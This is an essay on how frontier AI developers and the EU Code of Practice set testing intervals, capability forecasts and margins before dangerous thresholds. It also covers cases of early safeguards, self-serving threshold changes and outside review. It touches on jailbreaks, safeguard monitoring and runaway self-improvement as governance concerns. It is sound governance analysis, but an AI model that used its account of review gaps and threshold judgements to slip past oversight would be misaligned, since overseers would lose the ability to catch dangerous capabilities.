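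A result below 2.8 hours could reflect poor elicitation rather than slower progress. The developer should check for that first and keep the old date until a second test confirms the slowdown.

The developer needs the date in case a test misses a capability, and the trigger value in case the forecast assumed too slow a pace. Both fail once the tests saturate, so the developer should then treat the claim as unsupported until it has harder tests. It should also record partial progress, because success on a whole attack can appear suddenly, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network.

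Regular updates can't fix a badly constructed argument, and indicators only track the claims that the developer thought to write down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in industries where a failure can kill people, and argues that the AI versions are less effective because they depart from many of the basic methods.

### Anthropic's testing intervals

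Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set its margin in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic had to test its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also had to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous capability. It would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

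How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, gives an example of normal progress in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the same buffer lasts less than five months.

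Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Instead, it would argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change test results. It also extended the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

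The old rule had been hard to follow. In a review of the rule's first year, Anthropic said it had finished one round of tests three days late. Its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and it had relied on rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk as long as capabilities improved smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

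Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it no longer sets a testing interval in effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

The reports give a claim a review date but no expiry date. Each report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old when the next report is due. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fourfold in seven months. The extra analyses should catch most large jumps, but Anthropic decides whether a model is different enough to need one.

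Forecasts have a formal role in one part of the policy, the threshold for AI-driven research. Anthropic can meet this threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, so an expectation alone is enough. However, nothing obliges the company to produce forecasts on a schedule.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, links safeguards to a model's capability level. OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Models with Critical capability also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards.

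For a High-capability model, this order of events can work without a forecast, because OpenAI can hold the model back while it builds the safeguards. It works less well at the Critical level, because a model under development can cross that threshold while people inside the company are already using it. OpenAI therefore needs the safeguards ready beforehand.

Google DeepMind has relied on a margin from the start. Google DeepMind (2024) announced "early warning evaluations" that it would run often enough to have notice before a model reached one of its Critical Capability Levels, the company's danger thresholds. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company added an alert threshold to these tests, a score indicating that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

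To choose that score, the company needs to estimate the pace of progress, even if it never writes down a date. Suppose the critical level is a 40-hour horizon, tests take place every six months and safeguards take four months to build. The alert then has to come ten months before a model reaches the critical level. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the alert threshold should be about 15 hours, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold should be about 6 hours. A company that kept the 15-hour threshold after the pace had doubled would get about five months' notice instead of ten.

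The current version is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). It introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, which should help the company notice risks sooner. Google DeepMind (2025) describes these levels in an update to its earlier announcement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

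### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra legal duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool for meeting these duties. The European Commission presents it as one way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. For models released before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

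The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires forecasts. Each provider that signs defines risk tiers for its models and must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must give its reasons, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

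This comes close to requiring an expiry date. If a provider's inability claim is that its models are below the next tier, the estimate is a forecast of when that claim will become false. The provider has to make the estimate while the claim is still true, which none of the three company policies clearly requires.

The requirement is weaker than it looks because providers define their own tiers and can put off the date by setting the next tier high. A provider can also satisfy the requirement with a very wide range, like Apollo Research's for RE-Bench, from which a regulator would learn very little about when to expect new safeguards. The Code would be stronger if providers also had to state when they would start building safeguards and which percentile of the forecast they used to calculate that date.

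| Rules | What they require | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | A margin: sixfold in effective compute | Voluntary, since replaced |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Neither, but an expected speed-up can meet one threshold | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Neither: safeguards depend on the level a model reaches | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A margin: an alert before the critical level | Voluntary |
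| EU Code of Practice | A forecast, with reasons | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |

Company policy and law overlap more than the last column suggests. GovAI notes that the EU's rules and laws in California and New York built on company frameworks. Companies now write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to California's law and the EU Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in a separate document. A promise in a company's own policy may therefore have no legal force, even when a law covers the same risk.

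### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

Developers have put safeguards in place several times without having shown that a model was dangerous. In each case in the table, the company first warned that a threshold was near. The last column gives the time between that warning and the response. The true lead time is unknown because none of these companies established when, or whether, its model crossed the threshold.

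| Warning | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025: Anthropic reports a substantial probability that its next model will need ASL-3 safeguards | 22 May 2025: it activates them for Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
| 18 June 2025: OpenAI expects upcoming models to reach High capability in biology | 17 July 2025: it treats ChatGPT agent as High | 29 days |
| 10 December 2025: OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High cyber capability | 5 February 2026: it treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 57 days |

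ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, was a set of protections against the theft of a model and its use for weapons. Anthropic based the February warning on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May it had still not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It acted because the model's knowledge had improved so much that the company could no longer rule this out.

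OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions anyway. Its cyber warning was based on a measured trend, the jump in its models' capture-the-flag scores between August and November. On 5 March 2026, 85 days after the warning, OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards beyond GPT-5.3-Codex to a general-purpose model for the first time (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

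These intervals were too short to build safeguards from scratch if building them takes four months or more. The public warnings came late in the process. Anthropic had described its planned ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it activated them, and its teams were already building them. The protections included software that checks prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for subtler misuse, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. An outsider who starts preparing when a company issues its warning has much less time than the company had.

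Both biology decisions may have been early, since AI gave novices no measurable help in Active Site's laboratory trial. But that trial can't show the safeguards were unnecessary, and the companies had to decide before anyone knew the results.

The most recent case rests on a forecast alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's IPO prospectus. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

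The day before, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. An inability claim could therefore still hold for Mythos 5.2 but not for Anthropic's next models.

Acting on an expectation makes sense here because faster progress appears in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't calculate the lead time or later check whether the forecast was right.

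On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in general releases while safety measures catch up with development. A delay like this gives the company time that a forecast would have given it earlier, but it leaves a finished model unused.

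### Whether a developer can forecast its own threshold

All of these forecasts came from the companies whose products they might delay. METR's single test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was consistent with crossing dates 13 months apart, depending on the doubling time and the starting horizon. A company that wants a late expiry date could therefore choose the slower trend and defend the choice in good faith.

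Anthropic could also change the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The new version took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect this threat. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been easier to trust if Anthropic had made the change well before it had to meet the standard.

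Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI-driven research in April and July 2026. Under the July version, AI could speed up research dramatically without meeting the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. The company said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

Self-interest matters most when the evidence leaves room for judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, so the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

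The November declaration is some evidence against the suspicion that a company will always deny crossing a threshold. Anthropic made it nine days before its shares went on sale, in an offering that raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). But a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, which gave Anthropic a reason to be frank that it would not have in an ordinary safety report. Admitting the crossing also had milder consequences than it would have had under the 2023 policy, which required a company without adequate safeguards to pause. Crossing the research threshold now mainly commits Anthropic to more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and better tests of its safeguards.

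Outside review is the most obvious remedy. Anthropic's current policy requires it when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version, publish their own comments and must have no financial interest in the company. However, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold, so the company's own judgement determines whether others must review it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, can close this gap by requesting a review itself.

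Voluntary review can lead to public disagreement, as it did when METR disputed part of Anthropic's August report. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though Chan and Huamani report that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold, so the dispute was about how confident they could be in that conclusion. Anthropic's redactions limited METR's review, although METR was allowed to tell readers when its findings depended on them.

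In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes making some of these checks compulsory. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the whole frontier. Such a law would serve Anthropic's interests by also binding its rivals, but it would still remove one of the main excuses for a late forecast, the fear that a company that stops to build safeguards will lose its place to another.

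None of this requires companies to publish their forecasts, and they have a good reason not to, since the details could help competitors. A developer could instead share its dated forecasts with an evaluator in confidence and let the evaluator publish the errors after the models are released. Outsiders would learn whether the forecasts tended to be late, and by how many months, without learning how the developer plans to build its next model.
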